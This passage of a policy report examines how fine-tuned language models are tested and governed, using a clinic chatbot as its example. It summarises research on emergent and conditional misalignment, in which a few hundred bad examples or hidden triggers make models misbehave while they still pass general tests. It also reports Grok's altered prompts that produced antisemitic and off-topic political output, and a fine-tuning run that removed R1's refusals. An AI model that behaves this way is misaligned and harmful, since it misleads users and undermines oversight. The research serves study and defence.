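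They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the untuned model. For comparison, they did this with randomly chosen heads too. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to nine questions, each asked 16 times:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
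| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The intervention removed about three-quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models but well under half in the medical model, where random replacements also reduced it slightly. All three adapters were added to the same original model, so the result doesn't show that other models depend on matching parts.

These explanations are compatible. The shared direction might represent a persona, and strengthening that persona might be the easy solution. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each one with different data, models and training methods, so nobody has properly tested them against one another.

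### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when three-quarters were wrong. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tried similar mixtures in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. Their results show broad misalignment mainly when at least 75 per cent of the data is wrong, but their conclusion contradicts this by warning of a dramatic loss of safety at 10 per cent, so the paper is little help in setting a limit.

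A few hundred examples of bad advice can be enough to misalign a model's answers on other subjects if no good examples are mixed in. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5 per cent of that set, roughly 300 examples, had about the same effect, but 1 per cent had little effect. Some examples caused more misalignment than others, and the worst ones differed between models.

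Diluting bad data with good data can hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

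The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. With only 20 per cent insecure code, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python text. Wang and colleagues had found misalignment on standard questions when 75 per cent of the training data was insecure code, perhaps because the rest was secure code, which doesn't train a model in ordinary conversation.

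Some researchers object that training on narrow bad data alone is unrealistic, because real datasets mix it with good data. Dubiński's results partly answer that objection. They matter to a clinic because almost everyone who writes to its chatbot asks about health, the subject of the training data. The model could pass a test made up of general questions and still give patients worse answers. The contractor should therefore run such tests with the clinic's own system prompt and include questions set in a clinic.

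### Ordinary mistakes and the clinic's conversations

Most of these experiments used answers that were wrong on purpose. Wang and colleagues also tried mistakes people had made naturally, including about 5,000 poor solutions to mathematics problems and 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software. Some of the tuned models gave misaligned answers, but they also rambled, and tuning on good human answers had nearly the same effect. When the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. The feature linked to dubious characters was not very active either. None of these sets contained medical advice, and the researchers don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause misalignment.

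Sets of good answers give further reassurance. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 bad datasets, and on a benign counterpart of each, which in 12 cases had good answers to the same questions. They measured the change in each kind of bad behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before tuning and r′ the share afterwards. If the share rises from 10 to 28 per cent, Δ is 0.2, because the model has moved a fifth of the way from its starting point to the worst possible score. The average was 0.233 for the bad sets and −0.023 for the good ones. One model did reach 0.275 after training on secure code, but that was the control whose questions differed from those in the bad set.

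If 2 per cent of the clinic's 20,000 conversations contained poor advice, that would be 400 bad examples. This is more than the 300 that were enough to cause misalignment when a model was trained on bad examples alone, but 2 per cent is far below the quarter that caused mild misalignment in a mixed set. Nurses' errors would also vary, whereas in the experiments a language model had been told to write thousands of wrong answers. Emergent misalignment from these conversations therefore seems unlikely. The risk might be higher if the contractor had a language model write extra conversations, as HelpMum did for vaccination, and the model repeated the same subtle mistake throughout.

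Even accurate data can teach a model something unintended. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which models tuned on facts from a particular century then reasoned as if they were living in it. Clinic records from before a change of protocol could conceivably teach a chatbot more than the old protocol, though nobody seems to have tested this with medical records.

If the chatbot had learned from the nurses' daytime replies to tell people to wait until morning, that advice would not itself be emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues exclude such cases because both the question and the harm fall within the subject of the training data. Emergent misalignment would be more plausible if the chatbot also gave cruel or reckless answers to people who wrote about debt or loneliness.

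### Which counter-measures work

On standard tests, a small amount of good training can largely reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version tuned on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it on good health advice cut them to 0.5 per cent, although the advice had nothing to do with code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations and still got misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. If bad medical examples had caused the problem in the clinic's chatbot, retraining it on general conversations might leave it misaligned on the questions patients ask.

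Inoculation prompting adds a line to the bad training examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable. Training then links the behaviour to that line, and the modifier leaves the line out when the model is in use. In Dubiński's tests this prevented misalignment on standard questions. However, the behaviour returned when a prompt contained the line, and also with harmless prompts that had similar wording, including some with the opposite meaning. The method worked better when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. An honest modifier has little use for it, because it requires knowing which examples are bad, and anyone who knows that can delete them.

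Penalties during training look more useful. Paulo and colleagues report that, in a comparison of several such methods, none fully preserved the narrow bad behaviour while preventing the broad kind. A health service doesn't want bad advice on any subject, so this failing matters less there, but the service would need to check that the penalty still lets the chatbot learn local phrases and clinic procedures.

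Monitoring a model's features might give an earlier warning. In Wang's mixtures, the feature linked to dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while standard tests still showed no misalignment. To use this method, a contractor would need a sparse autoencoder for its chosen model. A rise in the feature's activity would be a reason to inspect the data again before delivery.

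### What a single misalignment rate can miss

Researchers disagree about how to measure the effect as well as how to explain it. Many still use eight open-ended questions from Betley's original study and report the share of misaligned answers. The choice of questions alone can change that share substantially. Haseeb and Tahir's medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 per cent of the time on their 168 questions and 38.9 per cent of the time on the nine they used for the attention heads.

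Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Across their eight models, tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on Betley's eight questions, unlike the original result with GPT-4o, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Tuning on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of zero on those questions, while Δ for deception was 0.31. Betley's questions tracked the overall amount of misalignment fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

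The newer test also has weaknesses. Language models score the answers, and their scores agreed only moderately with those of the one person who checked a sample. The test leaves incoherent answers out of its rates, and tuning made some models much less coherent, so tuning changed which answers were counted.

Susceptibility varied widely between models, from an average Δ of 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but recent models may not be immune. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters reached less of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, and they trained each combination only once. A contractor who tuned all of that model's weights could get a different result.

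## Who decides how a locally tuned model may behave?

Any test of a tuned model compares its answers with a standard, which someone has to set. A tester can call the advice "wait until morning" a failure only if someone has already decided that patients with that kind of pain should go to hospital. The decision-maker might be a company abroad, a ministry, a contractor or an engineer who can edit the system prompt.

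How much each party can decide depends mainly on who holds the weights:

| Party | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Trains the behaviour, writes the rules and can change both at any time | Trains the behaviour and picks the licence, but cannot change downloaded copies |
| Host | Can add instructions and filters, or end the service | Can delist the files, and controls any copy it runs for others |
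| Modifier | Can tune only what the host sells or agrees to | Can change any weight |
| Deployer | Writes a system prompt within the host's rules | Writes the system prompt and can swap the model |
| State | Can put legal duties on the companies involved, or buy only models that meet its terms | Can do the same to organisations it can find, but cannot recall private copies |
| User | Can give instructions within everyone else's limits, or leave | Can also download a copy and remove the limits |

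### The order of authority on OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published a ranking of who can overrule whom on the models it hosts. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how the company wants its models to behave, every instruction has one of five levels of authority. This is the order in the version of 27 October 2025:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
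| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
| Developer | Customers who build services on the models, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; customers can also change the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation, and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the customer; users can also change the defaults |
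| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, on matters such as style | Anyone, even by implication |

Two of these names are confusing. OpenAI calls the customer who builds a service the "developer", so the health service would be the developer if it used an OpenAI model. "System" messages come only from OpenAI. The clinic's own system prompt would therefore count as a developer instruction and rank below anything OpenAI had added, which the clinic might not know about.

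Fetched documents have no authority by default. A health service that loaded its triage protocol through retrieval would need to say in its system prompt that the model must follow the protocol. Otherwise the model should treat any commands in the protocol only as information.

Root rules are mostly prohibitions concerning catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. OpenAI also sets "red lines" for every deployment, forbidding uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism, large-scale manipulation and eroding people's part in civic life. Within these limits it gives customers broad latitude, reasoning that a business which restricts its users too much will lose them to competitors. This reasoning is weak for a district health service, whose patients may not know of any other chatbot available at night.

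The ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but a model can give bad medical advice when no instructions conflict. OpenAI distinguishes harmful instructions from execution errors, in which a model attempts the right task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose. If nobody told the chatbot to keep people away from hospital, no rule about which instructions take priority would have prevented the advice.

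OpenAI also admits in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version, teach something inconsistent with it or miss rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve changes. Outsiders can send comments, but they may have to look out for changes themselves because OpenAI no longer writes a blog post for every update.

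### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains how these rules apply to national versions of its products. It argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves, so most will want to adapt one. A local version may use local accents, respect local law and reflect local norms. Localisation may affect language and tone but may not change the substance or balance of the facts.

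If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must say in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. It must also identify anything added. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content. ChatGPT might tell a user there who asks about gay rights that the request breaks local law, so the user would know that an answer had been withheld.

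OpenAI makes these promises only for products that it provides directly to consumers. It encourages but does not require businesses that build on its models, and organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their members, to follow the same principles. The red lines, the root rules and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to these customers. But truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which a customer can override with an explicit instruction. A person could therefore have OpenAI's promise of balanced facts when using ChatGPT at home but not when using a ministry's assistant at work, even if both use the same weights.

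The policy and the Spec also differ slightly. In the policy, OpenAI promises that localisation will never override its binding rules in consumer products, but the Spec makes an exception for legal compliance. This difference causes no trouble if a law only requires ChatGPT to leave something out, because the notice keeps the omission visible. But the two would be hard to reconcile if a law required ChatGPT to present a falsehood as fact.

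A notice is also much easier to attach to filtering than to fine-tuning. When a filter blocks an answer, the software can send a message instead, but nothing triggers a message when fine-tuning has made a model less likely to mention a subject. OpenAI would have to test for such omissions, or keep legal restrictions out of the weights and apply them with separate software.

### The version for the UAE's government

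Albergotti's report on the UAE appeared on the day OpenAI published its policy. OpenAI's partner was G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials confirmed that they were designing the tuned version for government use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is a single anonymous account of what the UAE wanted, and details were still under discussion. The public would keep using the global ChatGPT, which would show a notice where Emirati law restricts an answer.

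OpenAI's red lines would apply to a chatbot for officials, but its promise about the balance of facts probably would not, because the chatbot is not a consumer product. Using the chatbot to find and punish dissidents would clearly cross the red lines, but giving civil servants a flattering account of the monarchy might not. OpenAI would have to decide whether such an account amounted to manipulation, and it would be judging a client whose business it wants.

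Abu Dhabi has since announced several AI projects, though apparently not this one. Four days after the report, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into back-office work, starting with procurement and staffing. In November 2026 the emirate's crown prince watched the signing of four agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes them as covering government rules, the state oil company ADNOC, investment analysis, and wider adoption of OpenAI's products over five years. None of these is described as a chatbot with a political line. But the five-year agreement covers government and education, so a politically tuned version could still appear under it.

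The project on government rules handles local authority differently. It grew out of work that began early in the year, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026). *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026) explains that the project translates a set of regulations into a form that software can read. GPT models then help officials check applications, each assessment refers to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The government can change an outcome by changing a rule that people can read, which is much easier to check than a change to the weights. So far the project consists of one pilot, on food imports (The Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*).

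Both sides call such arrangements sovereign, but the word can mean several things. In Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026), OpenAI's regional policy lead, Rod Solaimani, stressed local processing. The UAE was the third region, after the United States and Europe, where OpenAI's models could run on servers inside the territory. Local servers help a government protect its data but do not let it decide how the model behaves, because OpenAI still holds the weights and writes the root rules. A foreign government is also involved, since OpenAI developed its UAE data-centre project in close coordination with Washington, according to the company's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

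The UAE has more control over the Arabic models it builds itself. UA.News' *В ОАЭ представили ИИ-платформу Jais 3 для арабских диалектов* reports on Jais 3, developed by an Abu Dhabi university and Inception42. Inception42 is the G42 company that is also OpenAI's partner in the five-year agreement. In the developers' own tests, the versions with 7 and 32 billion weights had the highest average Arabic scores among open models of similar size. A government that wanted a political line could train one into Jais without asking OpenAI. But Solaimani says nearly 80 per cent of residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week, so a local model might not reach the people it was meant to persuade.

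### Estonia's school application

Estonia tried to change how a model teaches. Its AI Leap programme gives students ITI, an application that looks like ChatGPT but asks questions and guides them towards an answer. According to a presentation by the programme's head, Ivo Visak (2026), the education ministry pays half the cost and companies and founders pay the rest. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on the application, and that the Estonian Language Institute helps improve the models' language and cultural accuracy.

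Students began receiving ITI in January 2026, and many found it irritating. A journalist who asked for the writer Eduard Vilde's pen names got questions about why he wanted them. In the same interview, published by ERR News as *AI Leap project lead*, Visak accepted that the application should sometimes just answer. About 12,500 students had opened accounts by the end of the school year, and between 4,000 and 5,700 used them each month in spring. Students rated ITI 3.07 out of 5, according to Visak's article *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*.

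A headteacher quoted in ERR's *TI-hüpe jõuab algaval õppeaastal kutsekoolidesse* thinks that students who want quick answers will choose a free application instead. OpenAI's theory about over-restrictive services therefore seems to hold here, although the restriction may be good for the students. Visak now wants ITI to ask vocational students fewer questions and show them more. Users influenced the design by complaining and staying away, though they had no formal vote on it.

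The contract also gives Estonia some control. Its agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and the foundation that runs AI Leap has invited bids, worth up to €2 million, for a service that would run until August 2028. According to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*, the provider may not train models on user data, teachers and administrators may not read students' conversations, and ITI must direct users to local counselling services when necessary. If another company wins, the foundation will have to recreate ITI's behaviour on a different model and test it again.

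These conditions matter because OpenAI's consumer promises probably do not protect the students. The promises exclude organisations' subscriptions, and OpenAI describes the Estonian pilot as part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions. Greece and Slovakia may be in the same position, since tportal's *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja* reports that they have also made agreements with OpenAI for adapted school chatbots.

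The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the programme between January and June 2026, at the foundation's request. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarises twelve risks. One is "value drift", in which an application controlled by an outside company conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, shows how this could happen unintentionally. But another risk is that an application built in Estonia would be lower in quality and less secure than a foreign one. The centre does not claim that any of these harms has occurred, but its analysis gives the foundation a useful list of things to test when it chooses a provider.

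### Anthropic's protections for users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a comparable document in January 2026, which it calls a constitution. The constitution also normally places Anthropic's rules above those of the businesses that build on the models, and the businesses' instructions above those of users. But it lists several protections that a business cannot remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk.

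That last protection matters to the clinic. Under Anthropic's rules, the clinic could not legitimately instruct the chatbot to keep the emergency number from a patient in danger. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in its consumer products and only encourages it elsewhere, though its root rules against physical harm apply to everyone. The difference may be smaller in practice, because both documents describe what the developer is trying to train, and a model that fails to detect the danger will not refer the patient under either. Anthropic also limits the constitution to its mainline, general-access models, so a specialised version could follow other rules.

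### Grok and control inside a developer

A published order of authority assumes that the developer knows what its staff have told the model to do. That assumption failed at least twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it.

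On 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had altered the prompt early that morning and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor the answers 24 hours a day.

The changes to Grok's instructions that caused trouble in July were apparently authorised. The new instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to instructions that had been active for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company said the underlying model had not caused the behaviour.

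xAI had begun publishing the prompts by then, so outsiders could read some of the new wording and connect it with the answers. Publication helped people find a cause, but it did not prevent the harm. Internal review does not help either if the reviewers approve a bad instruction. The clinic faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because several people at the health service and the contractor may be able to edit the system prompt, and any of them could change the advice that every patient receives that night. It would take little effort to require a second person's approval, a saved copy of each version and a short test of emergency messages before a change takes effect.

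### What a licence can enforce

The clinic's contractor downloaded its model, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules do not apply. The contractor must comply with the model's licence and any acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

Most developers do not attach such a policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card (a page describing the model) and 85 per cent stated a licence, but only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. Permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model with few conditions, covered 61.4 per cent.

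The 21.2 per cent figure depends on what counts as having a policy. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would raise the share to about 40 per cent. Many people who modify the models would still not know the policy existed, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of what developers can enforce.

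Even a well-known policy can be hard to enforce. The developer must first show that the modifier agreed to it. An open-source licence needs no agreement because it is a one-sided grant of rights. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to if the visitor had no notice of them. The policy may also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights, so Chae and colleagues argue that a separate document cannot restrict them. The developer also has to discover the breach, and it cannot see what a chatbot tells patients on a health service's own servers.

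The legal basis of the licences is also in doubt. They rest on copyright, which requires a human author, but an algorithm sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues think copyright probably does not protect weights, but note that no court has settled the question.

A developer can avoid part of this trouble by writing its use policy into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama. In the survey, 17.8 per cent of the models had such a licence. Llama's policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine and other professions. If the clinic's model had similar terms, the original developer might object to a chatbot that gives medical advice with no clinician present, and the health service would reply that it employs licensed clinicians and supervises the service. If the developer won, it could end the health service's right to use the model. It could not use the licence to specify when a patient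 with chest pain should go to hospital, because the policy contains no such rule.

Modifiers also need information about the model they start from. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released small "distilled" models, which it made by training other companies' models on the output of its own larger one. Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base models, so a contractor who read only the MIT licence would miss some of its obligations. A model trained on another's output can also inherit its refusals and political slant, and model cards rarely disclose this in a consistent form. Safety information was often only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without any test results. More popular models were not documented more thoroughly.

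Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models. These would help contractors who want to follow the rules and give developers a firmer legal basis for acting against those who don't. Developers would still have no way to see most breaches.

### R1 1776, a modifier that overrode a model's limits

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, under the MIT licence. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, R1 refused to answer or gave official positions. A month later the American AI search company Perplexity released a version without these limits and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

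Perplexity said its experts listed about 300 topics on which the Chinese government restricts discussion, and it used the list to build a classifier that detects questions about them. It collected 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained R1 further on factual answers to them. It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the refusals had largely gone, while scores in mathematics and reasoning had hardly changed.

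DeepSeek had no legal grounds to object, because the MIT licence permits modification. The Chinese state, whose rules had presumably shaped the original answers, could not control a copy in the United States either. A political limit in an open-weight model therefore lasts only until someone with the necessary skill and money wants to remove it.

The method works equally well for any political purpose. Perplexity's staff chose the topics, and the company's view of what counted as a factual answer replaced DeepSeek's. Another modifier could choose 300 different topics and train a model to avoid them. Users of either model would have to trust the modifier's account of the changes, unless somebody put the same questions to the original and tuned versions and published both sets of answers. That comparison is possible because both sets of weights are public, but nobody outside OpenAI and its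 client could make it for a private government version of ChatGPT.

### What China and the United States require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those built on someone else's model. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Products an organisation uses internally are exempt.

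A 2024 technical standard, which China has since developed into a national standard, set numerical thresholds for this duty. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should. This requires a d′ of about 3.3, on the measure that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for system prompts. A provider cannot pass by making the model more cautious overall, because it would then refuse too many permitted questions. The standard therefore gives developers a reason to train political distinctions into the weights, which may explain why Perplexity had to remove them through further training rather than by deleting an instruction.

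The United States instead sets conditions on the language models its government buys. Under Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, federal agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model's answers should be accurate and make any uncertainty clear. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Agencies must also ask sellers for documents such as the acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report bad answers.

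The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, and critics object that a neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas is itself partisan. Defenders reply that a government may reasonably refuse to pay for tools that lecture its staff. The order doesn't govern what companies sell to the public, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions might change the public one to suit its largest customer.

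The American terms are closer to the UAE's reported request than to China's rules in that the terms and the request both concern tools that a government's own officials use. But the American requirements are public, so journalists and voters can argue about them. If the UAE has asked OpenAI for a political line, its residents can't read the request.

### Local authority and fixed limits

Countries have good reasons to want a say in how models behave. The National's editorial *It's time to teach AI* (2026) complains that people increasingly see the world through the English language and western cultural assumptions. A country that does nothing gets a model shaped by the choices of a company's staff in California or Hangzhou, whom its citizens did not elect and cannot remove. OpenAI itself argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean ruling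 on moral questions for everyone.

Local knowledge can also make answers safer. One of HelpMum's doctors knew how few ultrasound scans rural clinics in Nigeria can provide, and students in Estonia need the address of a counsellor there. A distant developer has no special knowledge of these local services and circumstances, and little reason to insist on its own view of them.

One argument for fixed limits is that a government that asks for a chatbot to reflect national values may mean the values of its rulers. People who disagree with those rulers have the most to lose if the model gives only the official account or helps the police identify them. Users also can't easily tell what a fluent answer leaves out. A limit that applies everywhere protects people whose government would remove it, and it lets a company refuse one government's request without explaining why it granted another's.

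A company that sets a global limit can also change it. OpenAI's red lines are promises in a document that its staff revise, and they do not bind anyone who uses a different model. Albergotti points out that strict censorship may push users towards open models that run on their own devices, and that dissidents could distribute tuned versions that question their rulers. But people can also tune open models to remove the refusals that prevent them from helping with a poisoning. Fixed limits are therefore most effective where a company controls the only copies of a model, which is also where the public depends most on the company's good faith.

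OpenAI's division between tone and facts is a sensible start, but many decisions about a public service concern neither. For example, whether someone with mild chest pain should make a two-hour journey at night depends on the ambulances available and how much risk the community will accept. A health service that answers to the district has a better claim to decide that than any developer. It has no such claim to decide whether the chatbot tells the patient that the pain could be a heart attack, because that is a medical fact the patient needs to know to disagree with the district's rule.

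In the clinic's case, nobody has written down either decision. The original developer's licence does not mention them, the contractor's 20,000 conversations contain whatever the nurses happened to say during the day, and the health service accepted the result. The health service could still write both rules on one page, have clinicians and a patients' council approve them, and test the chatbot against them. The developer can neither see nor change the chatbot, so it will not make the health service do this. Only the state can require it.

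## When do regulators hold the party that tuned a model responsible for it?

The European Union's main law on this question, the AI Act of 2024, places most duties on the "provider", the party that puts a model or an AI system on the market. Someone who tunes another organisation's model can become a provider in two ways. The first depends on how much computing the tuning used, and the threshold is about 250,000 times what the clinic's contractor used. The second depends on what the finished system is for. It would probably cover the clinic's chatbot, but its duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

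There are two routes because the Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model is a set of weights that can handle many kinds of task. A system is the product people use, which for the clinic is the model with its prompt, documents and filters.

### The one-third rule

The Act contains no test for when a modified model has a new provider. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. A modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training (measured in FLOP), as an indication of such a change.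 A modifier normally counts as a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to work out the gradient. The clinic's model has 8 billion weights and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while the contractor tuned it on 20 million:

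| Training of an 8-billion-weight model | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Clinic tuning, one pass through 20 million tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Continued pre-training on 150 billion tokens, as for Poland's PLLuM models | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Original training on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Even if the contractor trained on the conversations three times, it would use less than 1/80,000 of the threshold compute. N is the same before and after tuning, so applying the rule means comparing token counts, and the contractor would need more than 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have treated people who modify large and small models differently.

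If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it is any other general-purpose model. The Act presumes systemic risk at the 10²⁵ level, and the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose at the 10²³ level. For the clinic's model, the substitute threshold is about a seventh of the real one, so a modifier with a much larger project would have a reason to look up the original model's compute. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent.

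A modifier that passed the threshold would count as a provider, but its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. A modifier outside the EU would also need a representative there. If it released the result under a genuinely open-source licence, the duties to document the change and appoint a representative would normally not apply. Only those who modify a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks. Even if the contractor had used 250,000 times as much compute, these rules would not require it to check whether the chatbot sends people with chest pain to hospital.

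The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

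### Does compute show how much a model has changed?

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One of its examples is a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the compute that normally marks a general-purpose model, but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

Small training runs can also make a large difference. PLLuM's continued pre-training used about 1 per cent of the original compute but more than doubled the smaller Llama model's score on Polish culture. Williams and colleagues cite research that compared each improvement to a finished model with the extra training compute needed for the same gain. Most of the techniques, which included fine-tuning, matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Many modifications that use little compute would pass the one-third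 test if it measured their effect instead of the compute used.

Compute seems an even worse guide to safety, because the one-third rule would not cover any of the small tuning runs that weakened models' refusals in earlier experiments.

The European Commission has practical reasons for setting the threshold so high. It explains in its published answers to common questions that the threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify models rather than develop their own. A small company can estimate its compute before it starts, whereas a threshold based on behaviour would require thousands of modifiers to run tests to learn whether the law applied to them. The high threshold also suits duties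 that mostly concern training data, since a run that passes it will have used a lot of data. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach it at present and may change the rule as tuning runs grow.

These are good reasons not to treat every contractor as the maker of a new model, but they don't settle who has to document smaller changes. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it did not make the change. The likely exception is a modifier that releases the model under its own name. Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their contracts with modifiers. A company that sells access to its model can do that, but the developer of the clinic's model has never heard of the contractor, and strict licence conditions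 could make the developer lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Modifiers have no duty under the Act to report their changes to the original provider, so quite possibly nobody will update the documentation.

The guidelines also do not settle whether several small modifications add up, so Orrick recommends keeping a running total. The total matters for a company that trains continually on large amounts of data, but the clinic could retrain its chatbot every three months for 60,000 years without reaching the threshold. If a customer tunes a hosted model through the host's service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A health service that uploaded its conversations to tune a hosted model might therefore not count as the modifier.

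### High-risk systems and Article 25

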